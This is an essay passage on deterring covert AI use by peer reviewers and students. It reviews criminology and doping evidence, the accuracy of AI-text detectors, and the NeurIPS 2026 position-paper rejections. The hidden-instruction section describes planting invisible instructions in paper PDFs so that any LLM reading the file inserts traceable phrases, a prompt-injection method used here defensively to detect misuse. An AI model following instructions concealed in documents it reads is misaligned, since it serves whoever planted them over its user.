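But people with a longer suspended sentence had also spent less time in prison. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, as most of the studies that Roodman trusts suggest, then some of the effect came from their earlier release. He still thinks deterrence explains much of the result. He adds that the threat was unusually vivid because each person knew the particular sentence they would have to serve if they reoffended, whereas most changes in criminal law are much easier to ignore.

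In a smaller experiment in New Jersey, probation officers tried to collect fines and other payments from 198 people who could afford them. Of those who received ordinary treatment, 13% eventually paid in full, compared with 39% of those who received a formal notice threatening jail. In a third group, which received the notice along with community service and help finding work, a similar share (34%) paid in full.

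David Weisburd and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin remarks that they did not call it the miracle of certainty, and that being caught deters only if something unpleasant follows. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a guide from the US Justice Department's research institute, NIJ, leaves this out when it says that the prospect of being caught deters people, "not the fear of being punished or the severity of the punishment". If nothing happened to reviewers who broke a ban on LLMs, catching more of them would hardly deter anyone.

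Lana Friesen's laboratory study *Certainty of Punishment Versus Severity of Punishment* (2012) compared increases in the probability of a penalty with equivalent increases in its size, and found that severity deterred more. Becker's theory predicts this for people who dislike risk. In a laboratory, though, participants know the exact probability and penalty, and they may lose a little money but not their reputation. Outside it, people usually have to guess both the probability and the penalty. Friesen's result therefore shows how people respond when they know the risks, which they seldom do under a new rule.

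Nagin reads the evidence as showing that each addition to a punishment deters less than the one before, which would explain much of the disagreement. Going from no jail to a few days had a clear effect in New Jersey, while adding decades to a long sentence in California had a small effect at most. Impatience would produce this pattern, because impatient people give less weight to the later years of a long punishment. An institution with no penalty for covert AI use might therefore gain a good deal by introducing a moderate one, while an institution that already has a long ban might gain much less by extending it.

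### Perceived risk and reputation

Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, and Tyler (2025) notes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that being punished changes a person's estimate of that risk. In surveys that Nagin reviewed, people who thought they were likely to be caught reported fewer offences or intentions to offend. In some of this work, it is unclear which causes which, because people who often break rules and get away with it will learn that the risk is low.

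An exaggerated fear of being caught seems to have deterred drunk drivers in Britain for a while. In October 1967 a new law made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but most of the improvement disappeared within a few years. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman summarises, suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their risk of being caught at first. In 1970 the police gave only one breath test for every 2 million miles driven, and drivers gradually realised that the risk was low.

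Ross also studied places that raised penalties for drunk driving without increasing enforcement. Finland doubled its maximum prison sentence from two years to four in 1950, and in 1957 raised it to eight for fatal accidents. Accidents and deaths showed no obvious drop after either change. One reason Ross gave is that severity matters less when punishment is unlikely. The model also implies this, since an extra year of prison adds less than four days to the expected penalty when *p* is 0.01.

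People may also overestimate very small risks. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review, gives this as one reason why small changes in a low perceived chance of detection might have large effects. If so, a conference that has never caught anyone could gain a lot from publicising its first few cases. The British experience suggests that it would have to keep catching people for the benefit to last.

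Criminologists use "fear of arrest" to mean the deterrent effect of stigma and other informal sanctions that follow an arrest, whatever the court later decides. Mapping Ignorance points out that repeat offenders have already suffered these sanctions. Reviewers and students with clean records have not, so informal sanctions could deter them more than many of the people in studies of crime.

Informal penalties depend on other people finding out. If a conference rejects a reviewer's paper and tells nobody why, it imposes a formal penalty but almost no informal one. Informal penalties also depend on what colleagues think of the offence, so a reviewer whose friends all use LLMs may get more sympathy than blame.

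### Doping in sport

Doping is the closest parallel to covert AI use. Athletes break the rules to gain an advantage over competitors, the evidence fades within days or weeks, and those who know how the tests work can plan around them. The standard ban for a first intentional violation involving a steroid or similar drug was two years until 2015 and has since been four, which can be most of an athlete's career at the top.

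Only about 1–2% of the samples that anti-doping laboratories analyse each year test positive, but survey evidence suggests that far more athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes in 2011. It estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships in Athletics and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year.

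To protect athletes, the survey let researchers estimate the doping rate without learning whether any particular athlete had doped. Depending on a birthday they had in mind, athletes answered either a question about doping or a harmless one, and nobody else knew which. Suppose 200 of 300 athletes get the doping question and the other 100 get a harmless question to which half will answer yes. If 137 athletes say yes, about 50 were answering the harmless question. The other 87 or so were admitting to doping, which is about 43.5% of the 200 who were asked about it.

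This works only if athletes follow the instructions. Someone who ticks an answer at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. Random answers alone are unlikely to explain the World Championships estimate of 43.6%, because if the true rate were 20%, nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to produce it. Random answers cannot explain the Pan-Arab Games estimate of 57.1%, because they cannot push an estimate above 50%, although other kinds of misunderstanding might explain it. Andrea Petróczi and colleagues, in *Hidden figures* (2022), obtained much lower estimates for the same two events using results from a different indirect method.

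The survey and the laboratory figures also cover different periods. The survey asked about a whole year, while a test covers only the time in which a drug remains detectable, so an athlete who doped in winter might test clean in August. Even so, the gap is so large that most doping probably goes unpunished.

Even a long ban may not deter athletes who are unlikely to be caught. If an athlete who dopes has a 2% chance per year of being caught, a two-year ban means an average loss of 0.04 years of competition, or about two weeks, for each year of doping. A four-year ban raises that to about a month. Someone who believes that doping will get them into an Olympic final might accept either. The surveys show only that a severe penalty and widespread cheating can coexist for years. They don't show that long bans are useless, because nobody knows how many athletes would dope if the bans were short.

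### From offenders to reviewers and students

Reviewers and students differ from the people in most of these studies in ways that could make severe penalties more effective. Roodman suspects that most people who commit crimes have few other options because of poverty, addiction or mental illness, whereas reviewers and students tend to have careers to protect and time to think before they act. NIJ says that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A conference can send its rules to every reviewer and ask them to agree, as ICML did in 2026, so reviewers may know the penalty even if they have to guess the chance of being caught. In these respects, reviewers and students resemble Friesen's participants more than they resemble Californian burglars.

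The gains from cheating also differ. A reviewer may save only a day by using an LLM, so a modest penalty can be enough to deter them even when the probability of detection is too low to deter an athlete from doping. A student who expects to fail without AI has an incentive closer to the athlete's.

The findings on policing apply less well to covert AI use than the slogan "certainty, not severity" suggests. Most of them come from posting officers where crimes happen, but people use AI covertly in private, on their own computers, where an institution can rarely observe them. The arrest of Denmark's police in 1944 also had less effect on fraud than on robbery. The Danish tax results are more relevant. They suggest that an independent record of what someone did can almost eliminate cheating, and that announcing more checks can reduce cheating when there is no such record, provided the checks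 can detect it.

Drug tests and tax audits give the enforcer fairly solid evidence. Few deterrence studies have examined tests that often flag people who obeyed the rule, so we can't safely assume that more accusations based on such tests would deter as well as more arrests do.

In their review, Chalfin and McCrary also found considerable evidence that crime falls when people have attractive legal work, which leaves them less to gain from breaking the law. For a peer reviewer with six papers to read by Friday, the equivalent might be having only two papers to read, or two more weeks to read all six.

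## How reliably can covert AI use be detected?

The best text detectors almost never flag writing that involved no AI, and in most tests they catch nearly everything an LLM wrote from a simple prompt. They do worse on human writing that an LLM has edited, and sometimes much worse on the output of a newly released LLM. None can show whether AI influenced the judgement behind a text.

### How text detectors work

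Early detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM builds sentences by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so other language models can usually predict its prose better than a person's. The common measure is *perplexity*. If a language model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if every word had 1/50, it is 50. A detector of this kind flags texts whose perplexity falls below a threshold. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) also describes newer statistical methods, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which compare probabilities in more elaborate ways. These methods don't need to be trained on AI texts.

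Pangram, a commercial detector, is a classifier trained on a very large set of human texts and AI-written counterparts. Such a classifier can use any pattern that separates the two groups, such as word choice or sentence rhythm, but those patterns may not hold for an LLM released after the classifier was trained.

Both kinds of detector give a text a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be for the text to be labelled as AI. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more AI text. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

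### Reviews written, expanded and polished by AI

The most relevant test for peer review is by Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 reviews from conferences held between 2013 and 2017, before ChatGPT, and used seven LLMs to produce others. Some LLM reviews were based only on the paper and general instructions, some expanded key points from a human review, and some were human reviews that an LLM had polished for grammar, flow and clarity. The collection came to 50,156 reviews, including 2,000 that a disguising tool had reworded.

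The table gives the share of reviews that each of five detectors labelled "AI" in the harder part of the collection, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts.

| Detector | Fully AI-written | Expanded by AI from human points | Human, polished by AI | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | about 70% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
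| LogLikelihood | 41–46% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | about 22% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products, and the other three are free, open-source methods. Binoculars and LogLikelihood hardly ever flag human-written reviews as AI-generated, but they miss most AI-generated ones.

How useful Pangram and GPTZero are depends on what the rule bans. Under a total ban, a review polished by an LLM is a violation, but Pangram labelled 74.7% of polished reviews "Human". GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "Human", because it labelled most of them "Mixed". Under a rule that allows only polishing, these reviews are legitimate, so a conference would have to ignore "Mixed" and act only on "AI". It would still accuse about 3% of the reviewers who had used an LLM as the rule allowed.

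That 3% is an average over several LLMs. Pangram wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished but 5.5% of those that Qwen-3 had polished. GPTZero's error rate ranged from 1.3% to 9.2%. A reviewer's risk of a false accusation can therefore depend heavily on which LLM corrected their grammar.

Suppose a conference with a polishing-only rule receives 1,000 reviews, 100 of them written by an LLM. Pangram flags 98 of those. If all 900 honest reviewers polished their reviews with an LLM, Pangram also flags about 28 of them, and 78% of its flags are correct. If only 300 polished, it flags about 9 of them, and 91% of its flags are correct. If nobody did, nearly every flag is correct. The conference won't know which case applies, because a polishing-only rule doesn't require reviewers to declare polishing.

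Saha and colleagues point out that a 3% false-positive rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews. This assumes every reviewer obeys the rule and uses an LLM to polish their review. The real number would therefore be lower, but probably still far too high for serious penalties.

Reviewers can also break a polishing-only rule by accident. When the prompt included the paper or didn't tell the LLM to preserve the content, the LLM sometimes added new points to the review. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews from such prompts "AI". Some of these would be accidental violations, which a detector cannot distinguish from reviews that reviewers had an LLM write entirely.

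Detection might be easier in peer review, because the organisers have the paper and can ask LLMs to review it for comparison. Comparing each submitted review with 45 AI reviews of the same paper still falsely flagged at least 4% of polished reviews and 2% of purely human ones. A classifier that Saha and colleagues trained on peer reviews did better, falsely flagging 1.4% of polished reviews when its training had included the LLMs in question. When they left one LLM out of the training, the rate for reviews polished by that LLM rose as high as 11.5%.

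Rewording made the commercial detectors less accurate, but they still flagged most reworded AI reviews. Pangram labelled 92.8% of them "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero labelled 86.7% "AI". GPTZero also labelled 65.6% of polished human reviews "AI" after rewording. A reviewer who used a rewording tool to avoid a false accusation could therefore make one much more likely.

These rates apply to reviews of about 350 words, most of which Pangram analyses in one piece. They don't carry over directly to whole papers, such as those that the NeurIPS conference rejected from its position-paper track in 2026, because Pangram scores a long document in many pieces. Pangram is unlikely to wrongly flag most of the pieces in an honest author's paper unless something about the author's style repeatedly causes the same error.

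### Other kinds of writing and newer models

Other independent tests confirm that the leading detectors rarely flag purely human text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on AI versions written by four LLMs. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. RoBERTa, an older open-source classifier, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages.

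These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas used the test passages themselves to choose the best threshold for each detector and genre. An institution cannot do this, since it doesn't know in advance which texts are AI-generated. However, Pangram did about as well on medium and long passages with fixed thresholds.

Tests from 2026 used newer versions of the detectors, and some used much larger samples. The research group Epoch AI found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 4%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain little or no AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none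 of 9,687 human documents. One of these researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the results agree with the independent tests.

Desai and colleagues also gave general-purpose LLMs one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. In 2024, GPT-4o had done little better than chance at this task. Institutions may therefore soon be able to check texts cheaply without a specialised detector. LLMs can also explain their verdicts and quote the passages behind them. An explanation gives an accused person specific reasons to respond to, though it doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

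Most of these tests use old human texts because researchers can be sure that no LLM wrote them. But people who read a lot of LLM prose may start to write like it, so the results may not hold for present-day writing. Desai and colleagues gave 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human to Gemini 4 Carbon, which flagged 0.5% of them. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, so the true false-positive rate for present-day writing is uncertain.

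Detection rates vary much more than false-positive rates. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested detection on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 LLM versions released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each LLM reduced the abstract to key points and then wrote it out again, with no attempt to disguise the result. The detector Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI abstracts it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the LLM.

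The LLMs' age did not explain the difference, since Pangram easily caught text from some recent ones. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, and detection fell sharply when a new LLM's vocabulary differed a lot from its predecessors'. A detector trained on one company's earlier LLMs could catch over 99% of the abstracts from one version but only 3.8% from the next.

Retraining detectors on every new LLM helps, but it has drawbacks. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all the AI abstracts, but their false positives added up to 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 LLMs flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the newest LLM's abstracts.

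Detector updates can also lag behind new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Pangram labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts fully human soon after that model's release, and did much better after an update in May 2026. Pangram has since replaced the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, so their worst figure may no longer apply. But a conference that screens its reviews in one week can still do so after a new model's release and before the detector is updated for it.

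Detectors also miss more AI writing in some kinds of text. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only about 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when it received text extracted from PDF files. It caught about 71% of a set of AI texts in languages other than English, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. When Epoch AI asked LLMs to imitate particular authors, the three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, compared with 1% or less for simple prompts.

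### Second-language writers and short texts

The best-known evidence of bias in text detectors dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors labelled more than half of these essays AI-generated but were almost perfectly accurate on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, offers a possible explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which detectors that rely on perplexity treat as a sign of AI. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, detectors flagged fewer of them, even though they now contained AI wording.

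Later findings are more mixed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Turnitin sells plagiarism and AI detection, so it has an obvious interest in that result. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors may mistake autistic writers' prose for AI, but nobody seems to have measured this as thoroughly.

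To separate the effect of a writer's English from that of the text's subject, Park and colleagues used 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, both before and after correction by a native-speaking editor. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 open-source detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing reduced one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. So better English doesn't always protect a writer from being wrongly flagged, and some detectors seem to treat professional polish as a sign of AI.

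Park and colleagues didn't test any commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. Their results are a good reason to avoid most free detectors, but they don't establish whether Pangram or GPTZero still disadvantages second-language writers. Recent tests found very low overall false-positive rates, which limits how large such a bias could be, though a small group of writers could still have a much higher rate than average.

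Short texts are harder for any detector because they contain less evidence. According to a summary of Jabarian and Imas's study by Chicago Booth, the business school where they work, all three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, although Pangram held up best. Many answers on job application forms and comments on student work are about that length.

### The hidden-instruction test

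The hidden-instruction test does not depend on writing style at all. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed the method, and ICML adapted it for 2026 as follows:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases from the list at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF file, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review.
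4. If a reviewer gave the file to an LLM and asked for a review, the LLM would usually obey the instruction.
5. The organisers searched each review for the two phrases chosen for that paper, and a person checked every match.

A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. A human review is likely to contain some phrases from the list by coincidence, but they would have to include the two that the organisers drew. Suppose a review contains 100 of the listed phrases, which would be a lot. The chance that both drawn phrases are among them is

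(100/170,000) × (99/169,999), or about one in 2.9 million.

Even if a conference received 80,000 reviews like this, it could expect only about 0.03 false matches. This holds however people write, because the draw doesn't depend on the reviewer. A false match is also very unlikely to happen to the same person twice, whereas a text detector's errors can repeatedly affect the same people.

A longer list of possible markers lowers the maximum probability of a false match. One marker that Rao and colleagues tried was an opening phrase with 1,200 possible versions. The probability of a false match could then be as high as 1 in 1,200, which would allow as many as 67 false accusations among 80,000 reviews. Another marker, an invented citation with a random surname and year, had 109,989 versions.

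Rao and colleagues also set a limit on the chance of accusing any innocent person across a whole conference. If human reviews contain *N* appearances of phrases from a list of *W*, the expected number of false matches is *N*/*W*. Before checking which phrase belongs to which review, they set aside reviews or phrases until *N*/*W* is below the chosen limit, such as 0.01. They found no false positives when they applied the procedure to more than 10,000 reviews from conferences that had not used the test.

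A match can still mislead if a reviewer notices the hidden instruction and quotes it in a complaint, which is one reason ICML had a person check every flag. A match also doesn't show how much work the reviewer did. They may have read the paper closely and then used an LLM to write up their notes, which breaks a total ban but is much less serious than not reading the paper.

The test's detection rate is less certain. In the best version of Rao and colleagues' experiment, LLMs included the invented citation in an average of 98.6% of reviews. Agarwal and colleagues found that most LLMs followed the test's instructions more than 80% of the time shortly before ICML's submission deadline. But these rates apply only to reviewers who upload the file and paste the LLM's answer. If half of violators do that and the LLM follows the instructions 80% of the time, the test catches 40% of violators. Nobody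 knows what proportion of violators actually do it, and that proportion probably fell once the test became public early in ICML's review period.

The test misses reviewers who read an LLM's assessment and then write their own version, because they have no reason to include the odd phrases. It also misses anyone who describes the paper to an LLM without uploading it. The test works only if the institution supplies the document that the LLM reads, so it can't replace text detectors in most other settings.

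The hidden-instruction test does have one advantage over text detectors under a polishing-only rule. It won't flag a reviewer who gives an LLM only their own draft, because the draft doesn't contain the hidden instruction. Text detectors wrongly flag about 3% of such reviewers. The advantage disappears if the reviewer also uploads the paper, which ICML's more permissive policy allows for help with understanding it.

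### Borrowed ideas and borrowed judgement

Until recently, researchers had no good way to detect AI ideas that a person had put into their own words. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector that reduces a document to an outline of its claims or events, then predicts whether a person or an AI came up with them. In a test, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories, compared with 8% for Pangram 4. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 detected AI ideas in 98% of the same stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

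Ideas taken from an LLM can therefore be detected even when a human wrote the words. But these writers followed a complete AI plan, whereas a reviewer who asks an LLM for a paper's main weaknesses takes much less from it. Good reviewers also tend to find the same faults. If two reviews complain that an experiment had too few participants, a reader can't tell from the complaint which reviewer got it from an LLM. Rajendhran and colleagues say that IdeaLens works less well on short texts, and that nobody should treat its result alone as conclusive evidence of AI use.

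An LLM's influence on a reviewer's judgement is even harder to detect. Suppose a reviewer plans to give a paper 6 out of 10. After reading an LLM's claim that the main result is unoriginal, they lower the score to 4 and explain why in their own words. The review doesn't show that the score changed. Another reviewer could have written the same review without AI, so no detector, however good, could tell the two apart from the finished review alone.

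### What "unreliable" means for penalties

These limits affect deterrence differently. As explained earlier, if an institution punishes a violator with probability *q* and a compliant person with probability *e*, a penalty *F* deters covert AI use when (*q* − *e*)*F* exceeds the benefit *b*. The table sets *b* at one day and assumes, unrealistically, that the institution punishes everyone its test flags.

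| Covert use | *q* | *e* | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting text from an LLM that the detector recognises | 0.98 | Almost 0 | About 1 day |
| Pasting text from an LLM that the detector mostly misses | 0.20 | Almost 0 | About 5 days |
| Pasting text where the rule permits polishing | 0.98 | 0.03 for people who polish | About 1.05 days |
| Delegating judgement and writing it up oneself | Same as *e* | Same as *q* | No penalty is enough |

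When AI use is banned entirely and people paste in AI-generated text, detection is unreliable mainly because institutions can't predict how many violators they will miss. Nearly everyone they flag is guilty. Even if a detector catches only one violator in five, a modest penalty is enough to outweigh the benefit of saving a day's work.

When a rule permits polishing, the main difficulty is that detectors confuse legitimate use with cheating. In this example, a small penalty would deter pasting, and a severe one would add little except harm to innocent people.

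Testing the finished work gives no information about who delegated their judgement to an LLM, so a larger penalty can't help. It may even encourage this kind of use, because a reviewer who is afraid to paste an LLM's review can still adopt its opinion and write it up themselves. The extra time this takes may persuade some reviewers to do the job properly, but the others will still give authors an LLM's verdict.

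## What do severe penalties do to the innocent and to those who judge?

Consider an institution that runs a test on 10,000 pieces of work. The test flags 60% of violations and 1% of compliant work.

| Share of work in violation | Violations flagged | Compliant work flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 | 94% |
| 2% | 120 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | 55% |

A ban that works moves an institution from the first row to the second. Suppose a journal announces a harsh penalty and violations fall from 20% to 2%. Editors who had learned that a flag nearly always means guilt would be wrong about almost half of flagged papers if they kept assuming so. To keep the predictive value at 94%, they would need a test with a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

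Harsher penalties don't change these counts, but they make each mistake more harmful. If each flag brings a two-year ban instead of a warning, the 98 people wrongly flagged lose 196 years between them. Some will clear their names at a hearing, but someone who wrote an essay alone at home may have little evidence to offer.

### Wrongful punishment in experiments

In the simplest theory, punishing an innocent person weakens deterrence exactly as much as letting a guilty one go. Researchers can't test this with crime statistics, which don't separate rightful from wrongful convictions. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested it on students in Milan. Each student had €10 and could steal another €10 from a stranger. The fine for stealing was also €10, so a thief who was certain to be fined gained nothing.

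| Chance that a thief escapes the fine | Chance that an honest student pays it | Stole (first experiment, 48 students) | Stole (second experiment, 36 students per row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.2% | – |
| 50% | 0 | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% | – |
| 0 | 50% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

In every row with errors, stealing pays €5 more on average than honesty. Yet students stole more when the errors harmed honest people than when they helped thieves. The gap in the first experiment could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point gap in the second is less likely to be.

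Risk aversion seems to explain this. An honest student who is wrongly fined drops from €10 to nothing, while a thief who escapes punishment rises from €10 to €20, and most people mind that loss more than they value that gain. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this by changing the starting sums. When students began with €20, so that a wrongful fine still left them €10, the share who stole fell to 77.8%. Apart from the money, the students showed no special resentment of injustice.

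A severe penalty for covert AI use puts people who follow the rules closer to the position of the student who could lose everything. For someone who dislikes risk, a small chance of wrongful expulsion reduces the value of honest work by more than the expected loss.

The experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Its error rates of 25% and 50% are far above those of a good detector, and the fine only just cancelled the gain from stealing, so any error made theft profitable. The students also didn't learn what happened to one another, so shame could not play a part. Rizzolli and Stanca expect shame to deter people when some thieves escape, but to do little when honest people are punished, because being honest then doesn't protect people from shame.

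They also cite two arguments that wrongful punishment does less damage than this. Henrik Lando argued in 2006 that convicting the wrong person for a real crime doesn't weaken deterrence, since a thief can be blamed for somebody else's theft as easily as an honest person can. But a detector's false positive is a report of a violation that never happened, so only people who complied can suffer it. Isaac Ehrlich pointed out in 1982 that onlookers may mistake a wrongful conviction for a rightful one and become more afraid to offend. That could happen with AI bans too, at least until the accused persuade their colleagues that they were innocent.

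*In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) reviews this literature and finds several reasons to think that wrongful convictions damage deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. It uses this finding to justify the different standards of proof in criminal and civil law.

### Reluctance to punish

In Becker's model, an institution can choose the probability and the size of a punishment separately. Andreoni (1991) argued in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* that courts can't do this if they convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. As the penalty rises, the probability of conviction falls, and setting the maximum penalty for every offence may even encourage crime.

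Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, modelled how a judge might reach such a decision. Let *g* be the probability that the accused is guilty, *H* the harm of the violation and *F* the penalty. Let *w* be how much more the judge minds punishing an innocent person than sparing a guilty one. The judge punishes if

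*g*/(1 − *g*) ≥ *wF*/*H*.

The left side is the odds of guilt. With *w* = 1 and a penalty equal to the harm, even odds are enough. If the penalty is nine times the harm, the judge needs odds of nine to one, or 90% certainty. If it is 99 times the harm, the judge needs 99% certainty. In the opening example, a flagged person is 94% likely to be guilty when 20% of people cheat, and 55% likely when 2% do. A judge who needs 90% certainty would punish on a flag alone in the first case but not in the second.

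Feess and colleagues then tested the model on 144 people in Bonn, most of them students. One member of each pair could take €4.80 that the researchers had set aside for a children's charity. The other, the judge, saw only whether the money was gone, and could impose a fine of €2.40 or €7.20. In some rounds the money had a 50% chance of disappearing even if nobody took it.

When missing money proved theft, 86% of judges punished if the fine was low and 83% if it was high. When the money could have vanished by accident, 58% punished if the fine was low and only 31% if it was high. A heavier fine made judges less likely to punish mainly when they had reason to doubt that there had been a theft.

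A separate group of judges said in advance whether they would punish for each possible number of thieves among the 12 people in the room who could steal. With nine thieves, 79% would punish at the original fine and 76% at triple that fine. But the higher fine also cut the number of thieves from about nine to about five, and with five thieves only 49% of these judges would punish. Most of their reluctance therefore came from the lower base rate of theft, which made missing money more likely to be an accident.

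The judges' caution weakened the higher fine but did not make it useless. Feess and colleagues calculate that the higher fine would have cut theft from 34% to 12% if judges had punished as often as before. Because judges held back, theft fell only to 27%, so the fine lost about two-thirds of its extra effect. That calculation assumes that potential thieves know how judges will behave. Those who had to guess responded more strongly (78% stole at the low fine and 44% at the high one), and potential thieves in general underestimated how much judges would hold back.

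With 36 people in each role per group, the exact percentages don't mean much. Feess and colleagues also cite an experiment by Florian Baumann and Tim Friehe in which the size of the sanction did not affect how often people punished. Theft fell at the higher fine in both of Feess and colleagues' groups, so their results support Andreoni's claim that heavy penalties make conviction less likely, but not his suggestion that they may increase crime.

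The lawyers Jerome Michael and Herbert Wechsler argued in 1937 that witnesses may hold back too. A lecturer might mention a suspicious essay to a colleague if the likely result is a rewrite, but keep quiet if it is expulsion. Witnesses who do report a suspicion may find that nobody acts on it. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), Kevin Munger, a journal editor and reviewer, describes reporting three papers in two months that seemed largely AI-written and lacked a full declaration. The editors declined to act each time, some saying they couldn't. Munger doesn't blame heavy penalties for this, and the editors may have been right to refuse, since the evidence was one reader's judgment that the prose sounded AI-written. But reviewers whose reports are refused three times will probably stop making them.

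### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS, one of the leading AI research conferences, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. On 2 June 2026 the track's organisers announced that they would reject 178 of its 969 submissions for excessive use of AI, and another 123 unless their authors proved their compliance. The two groups make up 31% of submissions.

The polishing-only rule, which NeurIPS (2026) reprinted with the announcement, allowed authors to use AI in their research but required humans to write the paper itself, with AI "used only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had obeyed the rule. Violations could lead to desk rejection.

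The organisers checked the papers with Pangram 3.3.2, which divides a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates as more than 75% likely to be AI-generated. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. At first, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. The organisers found this surprisingly high, so they tested the detector in three ways.

They began with 159 papers that could not contain text written by ChatGPT, from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None of these papers scored 50% or higher, while 70.5% of the position papers did.

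Next they reduced the windows to about 100 words, because a little AI text can cause Pangram to flag a whole long window. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. Smaller windows also miss more AI text. Ten position papers that ChatGPT had written for the test all scored 100% with the standard windows, but three scored below 90% with the smaller ones.

Finally, they took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it in ways ranging from proofreading to complete replacement. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. When GPT-5.5 only completed a passage, Pangram never flagged the result if the AI had written 20% or less of it.

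The organisers then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Windows flagged | Further grounds | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected, with no ordinary appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high | 79 | Rejected, with no ordinary appeal |
| 50% or more | The author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected, with no ordinary appeal |
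| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show a process record |

### Was the evidence good enough?

The evidence is fairly strong that false positives are rare for authors who used no AI at all. The test on 159 papers produced none, though that would happen about one time in 20 even if the true rate were 1.9%. At that rate, about 18 of 969 unassisted papers would score 50% or more. But much larger tests on other kinds of unassisted text suggest that the real rate is far lower.

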